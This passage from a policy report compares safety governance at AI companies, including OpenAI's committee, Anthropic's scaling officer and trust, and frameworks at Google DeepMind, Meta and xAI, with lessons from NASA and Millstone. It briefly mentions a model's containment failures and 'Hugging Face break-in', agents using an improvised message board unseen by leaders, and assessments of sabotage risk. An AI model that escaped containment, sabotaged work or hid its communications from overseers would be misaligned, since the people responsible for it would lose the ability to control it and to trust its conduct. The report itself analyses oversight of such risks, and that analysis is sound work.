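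Other sources of information may help the committee more. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that their access appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" Altman had promised. Still, if the assessors could report directly to the committee, its members would depend less on the company's own account. Some staff clearly see the committee as a place to take their concerns. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, addressed their protest to it in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

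Two days after announcing the pilot, OpenAI described its safeguards from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The description was useful, but it does not replace the promised revision of the Preparedness Framework. The revision will need to set the standards for Critical models before the next such model is ready, and to state which decisions require the committee's approval.

OpenAI is reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit's control has some protection if that happens. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the company's charter that harms its special shares, and it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its rights. Not For Private Gain's summary of the agreements lists no similar notice period for changes to the committee's contract. Ending the right of approval would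 presumably break the agreements, but OpenAI might be able to narrow what counts as "safety and security" without outsiders noticing.

A listing would also make delays more costly, because investors would expect new models on schedule and the share price could fall when one was late. The directors would still have to ignore this when deciding on safety, even though far more people would be watching the price. But American securities rules generally require a company going public to file its most important contracts. If OpenAI's lawyers decide that the committee's contract is one of them, outsiders will finally be able to read it.

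## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, divides safety oversight between an executive, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer must approve important decisions about developing and releasing models, a power that comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework. The trustees choose most of the company's directors, and the Trust's powers come mainly from the company's charter, which is harder to change than the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to hold back, regardless of what its rivals did, models it could not make safe, though it still delayed its next model that November.

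### The officer's job

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives the officer six duties:

- proposing updates to the policy;
- "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions based on our risk assessments";
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
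- receiving and dealing with reports of possible breaches;
- "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

The second duty amounts to a consent right that the officer shares with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Together they decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for settling disagreements between them, so in principle either could stop a model by refusing to sign.

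But the officer also proposes changes to the rules and decides what they mean. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, separates setting the rules from checking compliance.

Under the first policy, in 2023, the officer had fewer duties and the rules were more specific. The board approved the safety tests in advance. Testers had to repeat them every three months and allow a sixfold margin before a model reached a dangerous level. The October 2024 revision expanded the officer's duties and removed these requirements, which gave the officer more discretion.

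Both known holders of the post are co-founders with senior technical jobs. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him. The policy does not specify whom the officer reports to, but executives at that level normally report to the chief executive.

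The officer therefore has very little independence. The best defence of the arrangement is that a co-founder can say no to the chief executive more safely than a hired compliance officer could. NASA also relied on seniority in 2006, when it moved technical authority into its engineering line. But someone who has spent years building a company's models will probably share the company's view of what is normal.

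### Deciding about Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If it had, the policy then in force would have required a written case identifying the most immediate dangers from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explaining what the company had done about them.

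Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic did not name the people who made the determination. Under the current policy, a risk assessment goes through five steps:

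1. Internal experts assess the risks, using tests of what the models can do and how they behave, and draft a Risk Report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the officer review the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve or refuse any plans that follow from it.
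4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Trust.
5. Anthropic publishes the report with some redactions.

The directors and trustees normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. This timing matters most in a case like Opus 4.6, where the tests were inconclusive and somebody had to make a judgement.

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the policy. None of the four thresholds in the current version concerns entry-level research. The closest is much higher and requires either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automated research.

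Raising a limit just as a model approaches it is uncomfortably similar to what NASA did with the O-rings. But Anthropic also committed to broader reporting, and must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers sabotage and other dangers, even if no model has crossed a threshold.

### When the Trust has to agree

The policy makes one exception to the rule that two executives decide. Anthropic might conclude that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk, but argue that its own models add little to it because rivals have similar ones. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

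This means Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to use the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make. But the Trust would be approving a report rather than the release of a particular model. One report can cover several models, and Anthropic can release a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not clearly require the Trust to approve it.

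The policy also does not establish who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. The officer probably decides this, because the officer interprets the policy. OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had a similar weakness.

### A stockholder with no money at stake

The Trust's main power is over the board of directors. Anthropic explained in 2023 that Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public interest against profit, but that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Directors therefore have good reason to put stockholders first, so Anthropic created the Trust as a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

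Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust could hold. The stock let the Trust elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust was to elect a majority within four years.

In April 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of its seven directors. If that majority is four, the departure of one appointee would leave three Trust appointees and three other directors until the Trust filled the seat.

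According to Anthropic, the trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The company's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company.

The trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information. The three lawyers helped design the Trust for Anthropic, so they know its terms well but are not neutral judges of it.

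In April 2026 Anthropic added to these rights, and its policy now requires regular briefings for the Trust. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. These powers could be very useful, since trustees who heard only from Anthropic's staff would have the same problem as OpenAI's part-time committee.

The Trust cannot block a release itself, except perhaps by refusing to approve a Risk Report. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's share prospectus states that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace the directors they had appointed and hope that the new ones would overrule him. The model could be released before they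 succeeded. OpenAI's safety committee is less independent than the Trust, but it can halt a release directly.

### The trustees

Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in October 2026. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Paul Christiano, another original trustee, is now on OpenAI's safety committee.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three trustees besides Shah, with the fifth seat empty. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in mid-2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, in October.

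The trustees are distinguished, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can bring in outside reviewers, but they have to recognise when they need one. Short terms make this harder, because a trustee may leave just as the technical questions become familiar. The director of Naval Reactors, by comparison, serves for eight years.

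A different problem arose when a trustee left to work for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the Trust. He was still a trustee when Bernanke arrived. Anthropic later announced that he had left to become its first chief global affairs officer.

The ban on equity prevents trustees from profiting from the company's success while in office, but it doesn't prevent them from hoping for a job there. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did on the Trust, and his government experience made him an obvious candidate for the new post. But the next trustee who disagrees with Anthropic's executives will know that they hired one of the Trust's members within a year of his appointment. Requiring former trustees to wait two years before working for the company would reduce the temptation,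 but evidently no such rule applied to Cuéllar.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and included "failsafe" provisions in case the design proved bad. These provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power over the board.

The company did not publish the percentages in 2023, which made the Trust's strength hard to judge. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Another essay, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, interpreted the charter more favourably, as preventing the company from disempowering the Trust while the Trust's special stock existed. But the Trust would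 have only five days to intervene before a sale of shares carrying half the votes.

Anthropic then changed its share structure for its stock market listing in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters |
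| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| A | The public and the co-founders | The other 49.9 per cent |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The new structure protects the Trust from impatient investors. Even if every public shareholder voted to abolish it, they would not have a simple majority, let alone a supermajority. The Trust's share does not expire, whereas the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days.

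For now, though, the founders have a great deal of power. They elect the directors that the Trust does not choose, and two founders, Kaplan and McCandlish, have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. If he is right, staff would have a formal role in a conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic's employees might well side with the Trust in a dispute about safety, but most would also care about the share price.

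The listing also gave some of the company's suppliers a larger stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, about $1 billion. They have little or no voting power, but a supplier can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did when it helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI.

### Five versions of the policy

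The Trust has become more powerful since 2023, as planned. The policy has a more mixed history.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version, with tests specified in advance and a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced the specified tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold, extended the interval between assessments from three months to six, and added a threshold for AI research |
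| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping states to develop weapons, and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching it |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the company's stricter security standard had to stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the unilateral commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, and introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals |

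Anthropic published a reason for every change, and many of the reasons are good. In 2024, for example, it said the three-month testing deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It also disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which suggests it was not trying to hide its failures.

Still, Anthropic had missed a deadline, decided the risk was minimal, and then doubled the time allowed. Drift usually happens through changes like this. One lesson Anthropic drew from the review was that its policies needed "more flexibility".

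Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. The 2024 changes mostly followed safety findings, since they came from experience with the tests, but the February 2026 change did not, because Anthropic justified it by pointing to competitors.

### The end of the unilateral commitment

Anthropic's old commitment, in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, allowed some flexibility. If the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level. But it had to reach that level whatever other companies did.

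Anthropic argued for dropping the commitment because the danger to the world depends on all AI developers together. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked over more than two years and make its decisions more transparent.

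The argument is plausible, but almost any company could use it to excuse breaking almost any promise to stop, since each can point to a less careful rival. It also depends on whether a pause would persuade anyone else to slow down and how much influence the company would lose, both of which are hard to know in advance.

Anthropic retained two promises to delay. It will hold back a "highly capable" model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is about to have such a model, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

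Both promises also depend on the threshold for automated research, because only models past it count as highly capable. Anthropic clarified that threshold in April and revised it again in July. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of such gains in one year, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

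Suppose, with invented numbers, that annual progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, since threefold annual gains take two years to reach ninefold. Under the July revision, this would not have crossed the threshold, because progress was no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense for detecting a sudden take-off, but it also means that AI could be doing a large part of the research before either promise took effect.

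Under the current rules, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, the officer responsible for upholding the commitment helped propose removing it. The trustees had no power to reject the changes, and the Trust's appointees did not yet have a majority on the board. Anthropic explained the changes in its public log but did not record there what the trustees advised.

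### The critics' statement

On 18 November 2026, shortly before the listing, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and raced to build AI that could improve itself. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

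The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction from AI. Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's marketing is misleading without agreeing on what the company should do instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the company's attempt to build self-improving AI as "reckless".

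The critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledge. Their claim that it did so "quietly" is less fair, since the company announced the new version, explained its reasons and published a list of changes. This openness lets outsiders see when a standard is weakened, but it did not give the Trust or anyone else outside the company a way to prevent the change.

### The November delay

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. The company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining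 to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

The six-week delay puts Anthropic at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. The delay is also the best evidence against the view that Anthropic's concern for safety is only marketing. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), but Mowshowitz had understood the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month after the prospectus, Anthropic slowed down without the rest of the industry.

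This also weakens the argument for the February change. If Anthropic can stop for six weeks without waiting for its rivals, it could presumably promise to do so under conditions set in advance. The company might reply that it can choose a good time for a voluntary delay, whereas a promise could force it to stop at a disastrous one, but a safety commitment is supposed to apply even when stopping is inconvenient.

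Amodei wrote only that "we" had decided. The policy makes the chief executive and the officer responsible for approving model development, so they most likely made the decision, perhaps with the board's support. The policy did not require the delay, although since April it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever the company thinks this appropriate.

The same two executives could therefore end the delay. They would need the Trust's approval to start training in January only if their case relied heavily on what competitors were doing. The directors could overrule them, and the Trust could replace the directors it had appointed, but someone would have to object first.

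Public shareholders cannot vote to restart training either, but the listing may still affect those who make that decision. Each co-founder had about 240 million shares when Anthropic filed its prospectus, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. They have all pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which reduces their personal interest in the share price but leaves each with billions of dollars that depend on it.

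## Safety councils at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI leave decisions about the safety of their models to executives. None is known to have a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members do not work for the company. Meta has published the titles of the officials who approve its models. Google has named a forum but not its members. No responsible body at xAI is publicly known.

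### Google DeepMind's two councils

In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described two internal councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg, analysed the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommended safety measures. It worked closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director of responsibility Helen King. The second council reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's published ethical guidelines.

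The Responsibility and Safety Council also received the results of safety tests on new Gemini models. Staff outside the development team ran these tests and withheld the questions from the developers, so the developers could not train a model to pass the tests. The council's members all answered to the company's leaders, but at least some of their evidence came from people who had not built the model.

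Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave the councils a formal role. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may soon reach a dangerous level of capability. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the two councils or Google's Trust & Compliance Council had to review and approve the response plan, which could include pausing the model's release or even its further development.

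Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer named any council or included the sentence about putting a model on hold. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), also omits both.

| Version | Who approves a model that has reached a dangerous level | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | An "appropriate corporate governance body" | General release |
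| 3.0, September 2025 | An "appropriate governance function" | Any external release, and large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research |
| 3.1, April 2026 | An "appropriate governance function" | Any external release, and high-risk internal use of models that could speed up AI research or evade basic oversight |

The framework grew to cover more decisions but became vaguer about who makes them. The wider coverage is an improvement, since OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in showed how much damage a model can do before release. But version 3.1's new governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google says it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities but doesn't list them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes much of the update but objects that outsiders still can't tell who can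 block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which amounts to a consent right. The forum is presumably the "governance function" in the framework, though Google has not confirmed this. Google also has not published the forum's members or any case in which the forum refused a model.

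Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of its parent company, Alphabet. It only makes recommendations, mostly on long-term questions. The report's description of Google's governance forums does not mention the two older councils. They may still meet, but their current role is unclear.

### What Google can accept

Whoever approves Gemini models has a lot of discretion. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the dangerous level, Google may respond by updating the threshold. This can be reasonable, because an alarm that goes off too early is not very useful. But NASA gradually loosened its limits on O-ring damage through similar adjustments. Any change to an alert threshold should be reviewed by someone who isn't waiting for the model's release.

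Google can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk of misuse if another company's public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The same unnamed function at Google that approves the release can accept this argument, whereas Anthropic needs its Trust's approval to rely heavily on a similar one.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised governments that it would publish safety information about its most capable models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Google published a short card three weeks later and added more detail at the end of April.

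Google replied that the March version was experimental and that it planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Under Google's interpretation, the card was early because general release didn't come until June. But an "experimental" model can do as much harm as a finished one if the public can use it. The same problem had arisen with Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, where the company that wanted to proceed also decided what counted as a release.

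The framework in force at the time had the same gap, because it required approval only for general release. Version 3.0 closed most of that gap by requiring a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Under version 3.1, Google can skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small group of trusted testers, but only if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Neither version sets a deadline for publishing a model card.

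### The outside control DeepMind lost

DeepMind's founders wanted much stronger oversight than this. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, but it never publicly named the board's members, and there is no public record of the board changing a decision.

DeepMind's health division had a more open arrangement. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, who could examine its work with British hospitals, commission their own audits and publish the results. They issued reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, they asked how far the division could resist if Alphabet told it to break its promises. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division's main team, and the panel ended. The company said that a panel designed for a British business did not suit a global one.

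DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, including a legal structure like a non-profit's, so that a single corporation would not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting the autonomy they sought. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

Google had commercial reasons for all this. It had paid for DeepMind and covered its large losses, and few owners would give up control of such an expensive laboratory. Google could also fairly argue that the health panel needed redesigning because it was built for a small division. But Google did not replace the panel with an equally independent one, and its 2019 external council lasted nine days. Each arrangement depended on Google's continued agreement. DeepMind's founders were bargaining with an owner, whereas Anthropic's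 founders still controlled their company when they wrote their Trust into its charter.

### A new chief and a displaced team

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge of DeepMind and now reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule at the time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that staff in London wondered whether Google was moving power to its California headquarters.

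Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that about 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. Some insiders feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* added that staff worried about losing access.

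The move means the team no longer answers to the people building Gemini, which is an improvement on paper. NASA separated its engineers from its project managers to get the same independence. But global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, so the team now faces different commercial interests and may have lost access to information. In 2024 Google had moved its responsible-AI researchers in the opposite direction, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*.

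Google's earlier Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the AI Principles, also changed departments, moving into global affairs in 2022. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, some members feared that they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. Google later broke up the team. It is too early to know whether the 2026 move will end the same way, but reviewers who change departments every couple of years will find it hard to build the knowledge and contacts they need.

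### Meta's two officials

Meta is much clearer about who decides. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, which the company announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, gives responsibility to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, and a Director of Alignment and Risk. A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and the two officials assign it a risk level. That level determines the security measures the model needs before Meta can consider deploying it.
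2. Staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk.
3. The research or product teams review the assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines "as needed".
4. The Chief AI Officer "or" the director asks for more tests, requires more safeguards, or approves the model.

The "or" is confusing because another part of the framework says the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. The director probably can't release a model without Wang. It is less clear whether the director can stop a release that Wang wants, and the framework doesn't require both to agree.

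Wang runs the laboratory that builds Meta's models. He also supervises the director and is responsible for providing the staff, money and computing power the director needs. Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA's safety offices similarly reported to the organizations whose work they checked. Reports that Meta has broken the framework will go to Wang, the director and an internal governance team.

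Meta's board of directors oversees the company's compliance, but the framework gives it no role in approving models. The Oversight Board has no say over which models the company releases.

Meta has at least committed to publishing a preparedness report with each major release, covering the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. The first report under the new framework covered its model Muse Spark. Outsiders can use these reports to criticise a release decision, but usually only after Meta has made it.

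### Automating Meta's risk reviews

Meta has a separate process for assessing the risks of new features on products such as Instagram and WhatsApp. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, along with requirements to meet before launch. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a feature before it could be released.

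Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks could now do much of the work.

Automation could make the reviews more consistent, and people who approve hundreds of trivial changes tend to stop paying attention. But if the product team's answers determine whether a feature counts as low-risk, a team in a hurry has a reason to describe a new feature as a minor variation on an old one, much as Boeing's employees planned to do with MCAS. Checking a random sample of the automated approvals by hand would show how often this happens.

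The 2026 framework still refers to a mandatory risk review for new launches across the company, but it does not specify how much of that review a person now carries out.

### xAI and Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of SpaceX in February 2026. It published a draft risk framework in February 2025 and promised a finished version within three months, but took six. In that version, from August 2025, xAI said it intended to designate "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A risk owner would be responsible for reducing a risk, which is not the same as having the power to hold back a model.

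The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with publishing fuller frameworks since then. But it concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to make decisions. No committee or official at xAI is publicly known to have the power to stop a release. In practice, Musk probably makes that decision, and he also sets the company's goals and deadlines.

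In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent staff from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts, temporarily restricted the chatbot and apologised. It blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate extremist posts by X users. The explanation was fairly detailed, but xAI did not disclose who had approved the update or why the new checks had missed it. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts but did not publish a model card for it until August.

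The accident came from a change to a chatbot's instructions, not a new model, so it could also have happened at a company with a safety committee. But a committee might have asked for an explanation of the failure before the launch. No one outside xAI's chain of command is known to have had that job.

### Should the people who launch a model also clear it?

Executives know things that outside directors usually don't. Legg has worked on AGI for most of his career, and the people who run a laboratory hear about odd test results within hours. The directors on OpenAI's committee probably did not know about the containment failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Executives can also meet the same day and order engineers to fix a problem without first persuading another body.

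Clear responsibility is another advantage, at least in principle. If a Meta model causes a disaster, everybody will know which official approved it. Michael Griffin made much the same argument at NASA. But the argument holds only if the company names the executives who approve its models, so it barely applies to Google and doesn't apply to xAI.

The case against executive councils is that their members are also responsible for the launch schedule. Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory whose main model was late, and Wang's job is to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. This pressure can affect even a careful executive's judgement. When a test result is ambiguous, they have more reason to accept it than to ask for another month. Adding colleagues to the council may not help much if they have the same deadline.

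Naval Reactors is the best counterexample, since its director both supplies the reactors and is responsible for their safety. But an AI executive has competitors, lacks the director's job security, and can lose the job if a model is late.

Executives should therefore keep running the reviews, since nobody else knows the models as well, but someone who would not suffer from a delay should check their decisions. Meta could require both officials to sign and allow only its board to dismiss the director or cut the director's budget. Before each release, Google could send Alphabet's board every alert threshold it changes and every case in which it relies on a rival's weaker safeguards. xAI would first have to appoint someone to oversee safety.

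## Whistleblower channels

A safety committee can act only on what it knows about. One of OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's unapproved test in India because an employee mentioned it in a hallway. In 2026, news of the first sighting of OpenAI's agents using an improvised message board did not reach the leaders who later needed to know about it. Managers' briefings cover what managers think is important, so a committee also needs a way to hear from people who disagree with them. A whistleblower channel lets staff report a safety concern or a broken rule to someone outside their line of management.

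### NASA's anonymous forms

NASA set up its Safety Reporting System in 1987, after the *Challenger* accident. NASA describes how a report moves through it:

1. An employee or contractor posts a paper form or fills in an online one on NASA's own network.
2. An outside contractor removes anything that could identify the writer, and alerts NASA's programme manager within 24 hours.
3. The manager and senior safety officials at headquarters agree on a plan and appoint an investigator. If the report accuses a supervisor of doing nothing, someone at least one level above that supervisor investigates.
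4. The case stays open until NASA has made every correction it agreed to.

The design protects people's identities well, but they learn very little about what happens to their reports. Those who give contact details receive a case number, which they can use to check a general status on a web page. Otherwise, they have to watch for changes in their workplace. NASA also warns that its computers leave a trail that the system's staff cannot control, so sending a report by post is safer, though slower.

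NASA's safety reporting system was 15 years old when foam struck *Columbia*'s wing. Engineers at two NASA centres wrote e-mails expressing concern about the strike, but these never reached the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers, separated from the decision "by distance and rank", kept their concerns within local channels. Managers refused their request for pictures of the wing in orbit, so the engineers had to try to prove the danger without the evidence they needed. Their damage briefing was later cut to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting.

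The engineers needed someone with authority who had to answer them quickly, because the flight lasted only 16 days. Anonymity would not have solved that, and they had already put their names to their e-mails.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that staff seldom used the shuttle programme's hazard reporting. This was probably not a sign that little was wrong. At the Kennedy Space Center, inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections between October 2000 and March 2003, or about one in 7,000. The board considered this rate improbable, and witnesses said that managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting contractors' work. Kennedy had also dropped its procedures for replying to whoever first noticed a fault.

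### The order at Millstone

The Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut had a worse problem, because its managers punished people who spoke up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year about the plant, a sign that staff did not trust the company's own programme for raising concerns. Since 1991, internal reviews at the company, Northeast Nuclear Energy, had repeatedly found that managers failed to fix problems and tended to punish employees who raised them.

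All three Millstone reactors were shut down by the end of March 1996, for refuelling or technical faults. That October, the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) made better treatment of employees a condition of restarting any of them. The company had to write a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an NRC-approved outside organisation to monitor how it carried out the plan.

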